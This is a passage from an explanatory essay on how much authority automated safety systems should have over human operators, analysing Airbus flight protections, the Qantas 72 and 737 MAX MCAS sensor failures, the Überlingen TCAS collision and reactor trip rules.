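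The captain was preoccupied with the engine and did not apply rudder. When he disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled all the way over and dived into cloud. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. The flight recorder had registered peaks of 4.8 and 5.1 g, about twice the Airbus limit, and large parts of the tail had torn off. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured. The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the instruments and listed his overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

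The aircraft survived loads that a hard limit would have prevented, but it might have recovered without them. The 5.1 g peak came during a pull-up at about 19,000 feet, when the aircraft was still high enough for a gentler one. The captain didn't know which way up the aircraft was. By his account, he pulled back until the speed fell to between 80 and 100 knots, far below the stall speed of about 155. He then lowered the nose, and the aircraft again exceeded its maximum operating speed. He recovered only after the aircraft left the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Pulling too hard was part of the problem, and a limit on the angle of attack might have helped.

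Lauber argued that an Airbus would not have reached this point, because its low-speed protection would have stopped holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. That is plausible, since the 747 had been slowing for about two minutes before the dive. Rogers replied that Airbus's own software has a separate control law for extreme upsets, which takes effect on the A330 when, for example, the bank exceeds 125 degrees. Severe turbulence from another aircraft could cause such an upset however well the protections work.

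### US Airways 1549

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the NTSB's performance study as attributing the nose's weak response on Flight 1549 to phugoid damping. This feature of protection mode reduces a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly exchanges height for speed and back. An Airbus simulation found that the aircraft had been in protection mode since 150 feet. The limit on the angle of attack did not hold the nose down, because the angle at touchdown was below even the alpha protection threshold, which had risen to 15.5 degrees near the water.

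The damping worked as designed, but it suits an aircraft with height to spare better than one about to touch the water. A soft limit would have left the decision to the captain. According to the NTSB, his attention had narrowed, which made it hard for him to keep track of his low speed.

The NTSB's simulator tests suggest that the low speed mattered greatly. Pilots tried to touch down on a path only half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, the path was 1.5 to 3.6 degrees downward, a range that includes the 3.4 degrees of the real flight, even though these pilots knew what to expect. Only an Airbus test pilot succeeded, by arriving fast, leveling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed fall. The tests cannot show what the aircraft would have done without its protection. The NTSB recommended that Airbus pilots learn about the effect but did not ask for a change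 to the control law.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law. The captain was resting, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

The copilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the switch to alternate law and asked him several times to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. By then the speed on the left-hand display had been correct again for about 15 seconds. The copilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick.

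The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, although the aircraft was still stalled. To prevent false warnings, the computers treat angle readings as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. Its nose was 16 degrees up, and it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

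In normal law, the copilot could have held the stick fully back without stalling. The accident is therefore good evidence for hard protection where it is available, and for the weakness of a warning that depends on the crew's response. But the aircraft lost its protection when its crew was most confused. The BEA found that the crew may have failed to act on the stall warning partly because it was difficult to understand what alternate law meant. It also found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

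The accident is less useful for choosing between the Airbus and Boeing designs, because a Boeing also loses most of its protections when it drops from normal to secondary mode. Even with soft protection working, a crew that did not react to a 54-second alarm might have kept pulling back despite the heavier controls.

In 2023, a French lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash, but on May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) explains that prosecutors had focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier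 sensor problems, while the BEA had concentrated on the crew. If the verdict stands, it means a company can be criminally liable even when its machine has handed control back to the pilots.

Since 2020, Airbus has been upgrading the A320 and A330 so that the autopilot can keep working through some sensor failures and more protections remain in alternate law. A backup system, available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021, estimates airspeed from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor, without using the kind of probes that failed on Flight 447.

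### What the accident statistics show

Airbus states that the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection have 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents. The reduction is encouraging, but envelope protection may not account for all of it, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways, and their airlines and crew training may differ too.

The figure also cannot separate hard limits from soft ones, because Airbus counts Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft as protected too. Comparing the two makers directly would be difficult because these accidents are rare. For example, if aircraft with hard limits had two accidents and aircraft with soft limits had four over the same number of flights, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 69% of the time even if the designs were equally safe.

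The accident categories are another problem. Flight 447 counts as a loss of control in a protected aircraft, although its protection was off. If a hard limit ever kept a pilot from pulling up enough to clear a mountain, investigators would probably classify the crash as a collision with terrain, and a table of loss-of-control accidents would omit the harm that Rogers feared. Flight recorder data would be more useful, because they could show how often pilots reach a limit, how hard they pull and whether exceeding the limit would have helped.

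## When the protection is wrong: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Stall protection is only as reliable as its measurement of the angle of attack. If that measurement is too high, the computer pushes the nose down on an aircraft that is flying normally, and the pilot has to overcome the protection. This happened to a Qantas Airbus in 2008 and to two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Everyone aboard the Airbus survived. The Boeing accidents killed 346 people, even though Boeing's stated philosophy gave its pilots final authority.

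### How false data passed the filter on Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of the three units that supply the flight computers with air data began sending spikes, or brief false values, marked as valid. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.

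The A330's computers used the middle value for most measurements, as they did for airspeed, but they treated the angle of attack differently because two of its three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and filtered out errors as follows:

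1. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings without comparing them with the third sensor.

A single spike therefore had no effect, but the computers accepted a second short spike if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. On Flight 72, the second spike showed an angle of 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 showed 2.3, so the average was about 26. If the average had been above 30, the computers would have left normal law and dropped the stall protection.

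Two automatic functions responded to the false angle. The stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch, 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

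### What the Qantas crew could do

The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick. He later told AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, that he had pulled it almost to the stop and nothing happened. The ATSB calculated that the stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft then responded normally, and the captain returned to 37,000 feet after losing 690 feet. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again. This time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, but the movement was gentler and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

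The crew had received alarms for two minutes before the first drop, including stall and overspeed warnings, which contradict each other. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The pilots could have switched off the faulty unit, but they had no reason to think it could make the aircraft dive.

A week after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both parts of a unit that showed this fault. It then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second memory and reject a unit whose angle readings oscillate (ATSB, 2011).

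Airbus had added the memory when it redesigned the filter to fix a problem found on a test flight in December 1991. The two right-hand sensors of an A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus's safety assessment had already listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" as a hazard, but engineers thought this could happen only if two units failed together.

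The ATSB found that the risk was within the certification limits, because this was the only such event in 28 million flight hours and was very unlikely to have caused a worse outcome. The rules allowed up to one event of this severity in 10 million hours. Airbus had aimed for fewer than one in a billion hours. One event in 28 million hours is about 36 times that rate, though a single event gives only a rough estimate.

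The design also limited what the functions could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike could last that long. The function that added 6 degrees worked only above Mach 0.65, faster than an airliner flies on approach. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

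### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changes how it handles at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its purpose, according to Boeing, was "to enhance the pitch stability" of the aircraft (quoted in The Independent).

Pilots control a 737's pitch by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing on the tail that can also tilt as a whole. Pilots tilt the stabilizer, which is called trimming, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. If the stabilizer tilts too far nose-down, even a hard pull on the column may not raise the nose.

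MCAS moved the stabilizer, and originally worked like this:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, it read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle was too high, it tilted the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt it at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it acted again if the sensor still showed a high angle.
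5. Either of two cutout switches beside the thrust levers disconnected the trim motor. This stopped MCAS, but the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

Pulling back on a 737's control column normally blocks nose-down trim. Boeing had to change this because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling, so pulling the column did not stop MCAS.

Repeating the movement made sense if the angle really was high, because one movement might not be enough. But when the sensor was faulty, each correction by the pilot prepared MCAS to act again. The design also took little account of the harm a false intervention could do. The MAX could fly safely without MCAS, but a false activation at low altitude could destroy it. Under the threshold formula for interventions, MCAS should have needed very strong evidence of danger, but it relied on one sensor.

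Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training. It had reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots already had a procedure using the cutout switches.

### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches. They landed safely and reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, but did not mention the cutout switches or the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight. Mechanics flushed the left air pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector, and the aircraft passed its tests.

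The next morning, the aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610 with 189 people aboard. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though their training had not covered this effect. About three minutes later, they retracted the flaps and MCAS started again.

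Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times and the captain trimmed the nose back up each time. Based on the flight recorder's timings, MCAS moved the stabilizer for a total of about 95 seconds and the captain for about 120. He needed more time because his switches moved it at only about 0.2 degrees per second, compared with about 0.25 for MCAS. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find.

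The captain then asked the first officer to take control. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, and in the last minute he trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds while MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23. The stabilizer moved from 5.4 to 0.3 on the cockpit scale, where 0 is the nose-down limit. The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and his pull on the column then reached 93 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff.

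The captain could stop MCAS each time by trimming, but neither pilot recognized that the runaway stabilizer procedure would stop it permanently. One reason may be that a 737's stabilizer often moves automatically during a normal climb. MCAS also stopped whenever the captain trimmed, so its movements did not look like a continuous runaway. The stall warning, disagreeing instruments and calls from air traffic control also distracted the crew.

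An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed toward the cause. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, Indonesia's investigators blamed the crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The pilots on the earlier flight saved the aircraft without knowing about MCAS. Still, a design that depends on each crew diagnosing an undocumented system has very little margin for error.

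### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabilizer moved without their command. On March 10, 2019, the left angle sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, failed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down twice, and the crew used the cutout switches, as the procedure required.

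By then the stabilizer was far out of position. The engines were still near takeoff thrust, so the aircraft was flying very fast, and the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The crew apparently restored electric power to the trim motor and briefly trimmed the nose up. MCAS activated again about five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

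Ethiopia's final report names MCAS activation as the only probable cause of the accident, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service. The NTSB (2023) criticized the report's "insufficient attention to the human performance aspects" of the accident. The BEA also thought a deeper analysis of the crew's performance would provide lessons beyond MCAS, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*.

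The criticism of the crew is reasonable, since less thrust would have made the trim wheel easier to turn, and using the electric trim for longer before the cutout would have left less to correct. But the crew faced a stall warning, conflicting instruments and a nose-down aircraft close to the ground. Boeing had relied on pilots to contain the failure, and its own design made that harder.

### The redesign of MCAS

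Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. The FAA approved its return in November 2020 with these changes:

| Change | What it repairs |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One faulty sensor can no longer activate it |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes high | A pilot's correction no longer leads to another activation |
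| MCAS cannot move the stabilizer farther than the pilot can counter with the column | The pilot keeps control even without trimming |
| The sensor disagreement alert works on every MAX | The crew learns that a sensor may be wrong |
| Manuals describe MCAS, and pilots practice runaway stabilizer failures in a simulator | The crew knows what is acting and how to stop it |

With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the pilots can fly without it. The A330 has three sensors and can usually keep its protection after one fails, but this requires a more complicated filter. Qantas 72 showed that such a filter can also have flaws.

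The limit on movement is the most robust of these changes because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the fault. Suppose that a machine moves a control at rate *m* and the operator needs time *T* to notice, understand and respond. By then the operator has to counter a displacement of *mT*. If *K* is the largest displacement the operator can counter, recovery requires

*mT* ≤ *K*

At 0.25 degrees per second, a pilot who responds after four seconds has to counter 1 degree, while one who takes eight seconds has to counter 2. The original MCAS could also add another movement after each interruption. If the designer limits the total displacement to *K* or less, a slow response no longer causes the pilot to lose control of the aircraft, although the pilot still has to pull back on the control column.

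### The JetBlue dive of 2025

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* states that the autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes the agency's records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

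JetBlue traced the fault to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On November 28, Airbus warned that solar flares could expose a vulnerability in ELACs running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators might move sharply enough to overstress the aircraft.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the European regulator issued an emergency order the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that around 6,000 aircraft were affected and that most needed only a simple software update. The FAA's order covered about 545 of them, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines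 Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The cause is still uncertain. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather center, notes that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October, so most experts it cites consider a cosmic ray more likely. The BEA notice mentions only that the dive probably occurred during a switch from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer, cite this as evidence against the radiation explanation. But the two explanations are compatible, because corrupted data could have triggered the switch.

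The NTSB published a preliminary report in January 2026. The agency's record lists the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was still open in August 2026. Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had established the cause, which was sensible because the update was cheap and the worst case was the loss of an aircraft.

### What an operator needs to correct a machine

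These flights suggest that a human override is usable only if the operator knows that the machine is acting, can reach an off switch, has enough time to use it, and has enough physical control to recover afterward.

The Qantas and Lion Air crews both noticed immediately that something was wrong, but they could not tell which system was responsible, so they did not know which switch would stop it. Alarms can make the responsible system harder to identify, because a single bad sensor may set off several alarms that seem to have different causes. A useful alert would name the system moving the controls and the measurement it is using.

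An off switch may also disable something the operator needs. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo the nose-down trim MCAS had applied. The Ethiopian crew could keep MCAS off or get electric trim back, but not both. A separate switch for MCAS would have avoided this choice.

To recover, a crew needs both physical control and enough time to use it. The Ethiopian crew reached the right switch, but by then they lacked the strength to move the stabilizer back by hand. The Qantas captain had no control for 1.8 seconds but recovered easily because the aircraft was seven miles up. Faster reactions could not have prevented the first drop, so only better software or a tighter limit on the elevators could have protected the passengers.

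Authority should not exceed ability (*A* ≤ *B*), but Boeing gave pilots authority over MCAS without ensuring that they had the ability to use it. On the JetBlue flight, however, the autopilot ended the dive, so switching off all automation at the first sign of trouble would have removed the system that was correcting the fault.

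## Collision avoidance against air traffic control: the Überlingen accident

MCAS and the Airbus protections move an aircraft's controls, but the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only gives pilots instructions. These can contradict the instructions of an air traffic controller, which pilots must normally follow. On July 1, 2002, two airliners were on a collision course above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One crew obeyed TCAS, and the other obeyed a controller who could not see the TCAS instructions. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

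### How TCAS works

Controllers normally keep cruising airliners at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. TCAS is a last resort for when that separation fails, and it works without ground equipment. It sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The delay of the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS repeats this about once a second and estimates the time until the aircraft are closest, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed.

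The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account of the accident, describes what happens above 20,000 feet:

1. About 48 seconds before the closest point, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft but not maneuver.
2. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft will pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.
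3. If this is not enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet per minute.
4. Once the danger has passed, TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and the pilot returns to the altitude the controller assigned.

TCAS resolution advisories call for vertical maneuvers, never turns. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The maneuver is gentle. The designers assume that a pilot waits five seconds and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of a g, which moves the aircraft about 700 feet in 35 seconds. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one complies and the other stays level, they pass about 700 feet apart. If both climb or both descend, the maneuver adds almost no separation.

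### The last minute before the collision

A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, closing at about 710 knots.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague was resting, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus toward Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on a different frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar screen, and he did not realize that the warning was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own warning two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone him.

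The BFU reconstructed the rest from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
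| 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out that TCAS is calling for a climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again repeats the advice |
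| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the control room. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the 757 descending eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the 757 was on their right, when it was on their left.

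The crews could see each other's lights, but at night, with no horizon or ground to compare them with, they could not judge the other aircraft's height until the last few seconds.

TCAS could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The designers included this condition, among others, because frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended at nearly the same altitude, so the condition was never met and TCAS kept issuing the Tupolev a climb advisory.

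### Conflicting rules

The Tupolev's manual listed visual lookout and correct execution of controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere it prohibited any maneuver contrary to a TCAS advisory. Once the controller had told the crew to descend and TCAS had issued an advisory to climb, the crew could not comply with both passages.

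Little clear guidance was available for writing the manual. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to decide how to resolve a conflict. A separate ICAO document warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to respond to advisories without delay, but it also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller came first. European guidance said the advisory should prevail, but it did not bind the Russian operator of the Tupolev or the Bahraini operator of the 757.

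Training added to the difference between the crews. The 757's pilots had practiced responding to advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev's pilots had not, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS.

Controllers had a clearer rule, which was not to interfere with an aircraft's path once its pilot reported following an advisory. But the rule applied only after the pilot reported this by radio, and the 757's crew could not do so until 23 seconds after their advisory. At first the captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and then the frequency was busy with the controller's second order to the Tupolev.

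ICAO's wording was close to Billings's principle that the human operator must be in command. The BFU agreed that, in principle, the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot who receives a resolution advisory "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

### The case for obeying the controller

There was a reasonable argument for ranking the controller first. Controllers see all the traffic in their area and plan several minutes ahead, while TCAS detects only nearby aircraft with working transponders. A pilot who suddenly leaves an assigned altitude may fly into the path of a third aircraft. Aircraft also carried no backup TCAS unit, and an airline could keep flying an aircraft for up to ten days with a broken one.

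Law (2002), who managed Eurocontrol's collision avoidance program, answered this argument in a safety bulletin that was in preparation when the accident happened. Controllers' radar updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed altitude in steps of 100 feet. The displayed altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft could be wrong by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updated every second and could work in steps of 25 feet. The controller had a fuller picture of the surrounding traffic, but TCAS had more precise positions for the two closest aircraft, and precision matters more with half a minute left. A controller also has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and explain it over the radio, whereas TCAS does all this in less than a second.

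Disobeying TCAS can increase the risk to a third aircraft. In one encounter that Law describes, a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend while TCAS issued an instruction to climb. When the pilot descended, TCAS instructed the other aircraft, an ATR 72 already descending on its own advisory, to descend faster. This took the ATR much lower than its first advisory would have, and into a new conflict with an aircraft below. If the 737 had climbed, the first two aircraft would have passed 600 feet apart.

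### The near-collision over Japan

An almost identical conflict had occurred 17 months before Überlingen. On January 31, 2001, a controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through the altitude of a DC-10 near Yaizu in Japan, then noticed the mistake and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS directed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) reports that the 747's pilot obeyed the controller, believing the order took all the traffic into account. He could also see the DC-10 and judged that descending would avoid it.

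The two aircraft descended toward each other. At the last moment, the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew steepened their descent, and the 747 passed an estimated 130 feet below the DC-10. The sudden maneuvers injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. The two aircraft carried 677 people, so a collision would have killed more people than any other aviation accident in history.

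This near-collision took place in excellent visibility, which weakens the argument that pilots can safely disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft. The Japanese investigators found that ICAO's provisions were not clear enough, but ICAO had not clarified them by the time of the Überlingen accident.

### Why partial obedience is worse than either rule

The crews at Überlingen would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. If both had followed the controller, the 757 would have stayed level, and the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the impact, would have passed well below it. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and passed well above the 757.

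A simple model shows the general problem. Suppose a controller tells crew A to descend just as TCAS tells A to climb and B to descend. Each crew independently follows TCAS with probability *q* and otherwise does what the controller wants, which for B means staying level. Both aircraft descend only if A follows the controller and B follows TCAS:

P(both descend) = *q*(1 − *q*)

This probability is zero if everybody follows the controller (*q* = 0) or everybody follows TCAS (*q* = 1). It is highest, at 25%, when crews are equally likely to do either. Persuading a few more pilots to follow TCAS can therefore make this kind of conflict more dangerous if fewer than half already do. For the same reason, a rule that each country or airline can interpret for itself is a poor compromise.

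The two consistent rules are equally good under the formula, but it assumes that the controller has noticed the conflict. TCAS exists largely for cases in which the controller has missed it. Crews on different frequencies also cannot hear each other's orders, while their TCAS computers coordinate automatically.

The BFU recommended a single worldwide rule in October 2002, and ICAO adopted one in 2003. The rule, as quoted in ACAS II Bulletin, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. Pilots may disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and even then they must not maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory.

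The rule gives TCAS authority over the controller, but the pilot still flies the aircraft. TCAS only recommends an action, which places it at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Once the conflict is over, the controller's instructions bind the pilot again. Until then, the controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from others that the maneuver affects.

Pilots sometimes defer to TCAS too early. Drozdowski (2017), in *ATC vertical rate and heading instructions*, describes an Embraer whose crew stopped descending because of a traffic advisory, although the other aircraft was no threat. The controller had ordered the descent to get the Embraer below a third aircraft, and then had to turn the Embraer to keep those two apart. Until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, pilots still have reason to trust the controller, who has a wider view of the traffic.

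### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots complied with no more than 33% of advisories to climb or descend, by either of two scoring methods and whether checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

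The figure overstates the problem because a correct response can narrowly fail a test at eight seconds. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate. The second scoring method allows for this. Under it, about 40% of pilots moved in the right direction but too weakly, and about 5% went the wrong way. FlightGlobal reported wrong-way responses of up to 22% from an earlier analysis, so the wrong-way rate depends heavily on how researchers define it.

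Compliance also looks better in an experiment that measured how long pilots followed each advisory. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

Most weak responses are less dangerous than the one at Überlingen. In 84% of the European encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so there was no second crew following a coordinated instruction. But if 5% of pilots go the wrong way, independently of one another, at least one pilot will do so in about one in ten encounters where both aircraft receive advisories.

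### Flying the advisory automatically

TCAS depends on the pilot's response, so like any warning, it can fail if the pilot reacts too slowly or incorrectly. Partly out of concern about this, Airbus designed the A380 and A350 to fly advisories automatically, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, which should help pilots take the remaining ones seriously.

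An automatic response removes the pilots' delay and weak pull on the controls, but it may not remove the conflict with the controller's instructions. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that TCAS issued its advisory to climb. An autopilot that could fly the advisory would have helped only if the crew had left it on or if it could have taken control back from them.

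Pilots may also be least willing to let the machine fly when its maneuver looks wrong. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased full compliance overall. But when TCAS advised a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, automation greatly reduced the share of time the aircraft followed the advisory.

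## Written override rules for reactors, trains and cars

The crews at Überlingen had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Written rules for reactors, trains and cars do settle who may overrule whom, but in different ways. A reactor's protection system must complete any protective action it starts. A train driver needs a signaller's order to pass the point where the system stops the train, while a car driver can cancel automatic braking without anyone's permission.

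### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Its protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature. If one crosses a preset limit, the system inserts control rods into the core within seconds to absorb the neutrons, without needing anyone's approval. Engineers call this a trip or scram.

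A trip alone does not make the reactor safe, because the radioactive products of the split atoms keep giving off heat, about 6% of full power at first and still more than 1% an hour later. The protection system therefore has other functions, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in 1999 include injecting water into the reactor and sealing the containment building.

The main US design standard for these systems is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Federal regulations require a plant to meet either IEEE 603 or its predecessor, IEEE 279, depending partly on when the NRC licensed the plant. Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603 requires a protective action, once begun, to continue until it is complete. Returning the system to normal then takes a deliberate act by an operator. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a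 guide from the 1970s, applies the same rule to actions that a person starts: "once initiated, it will go to completion".

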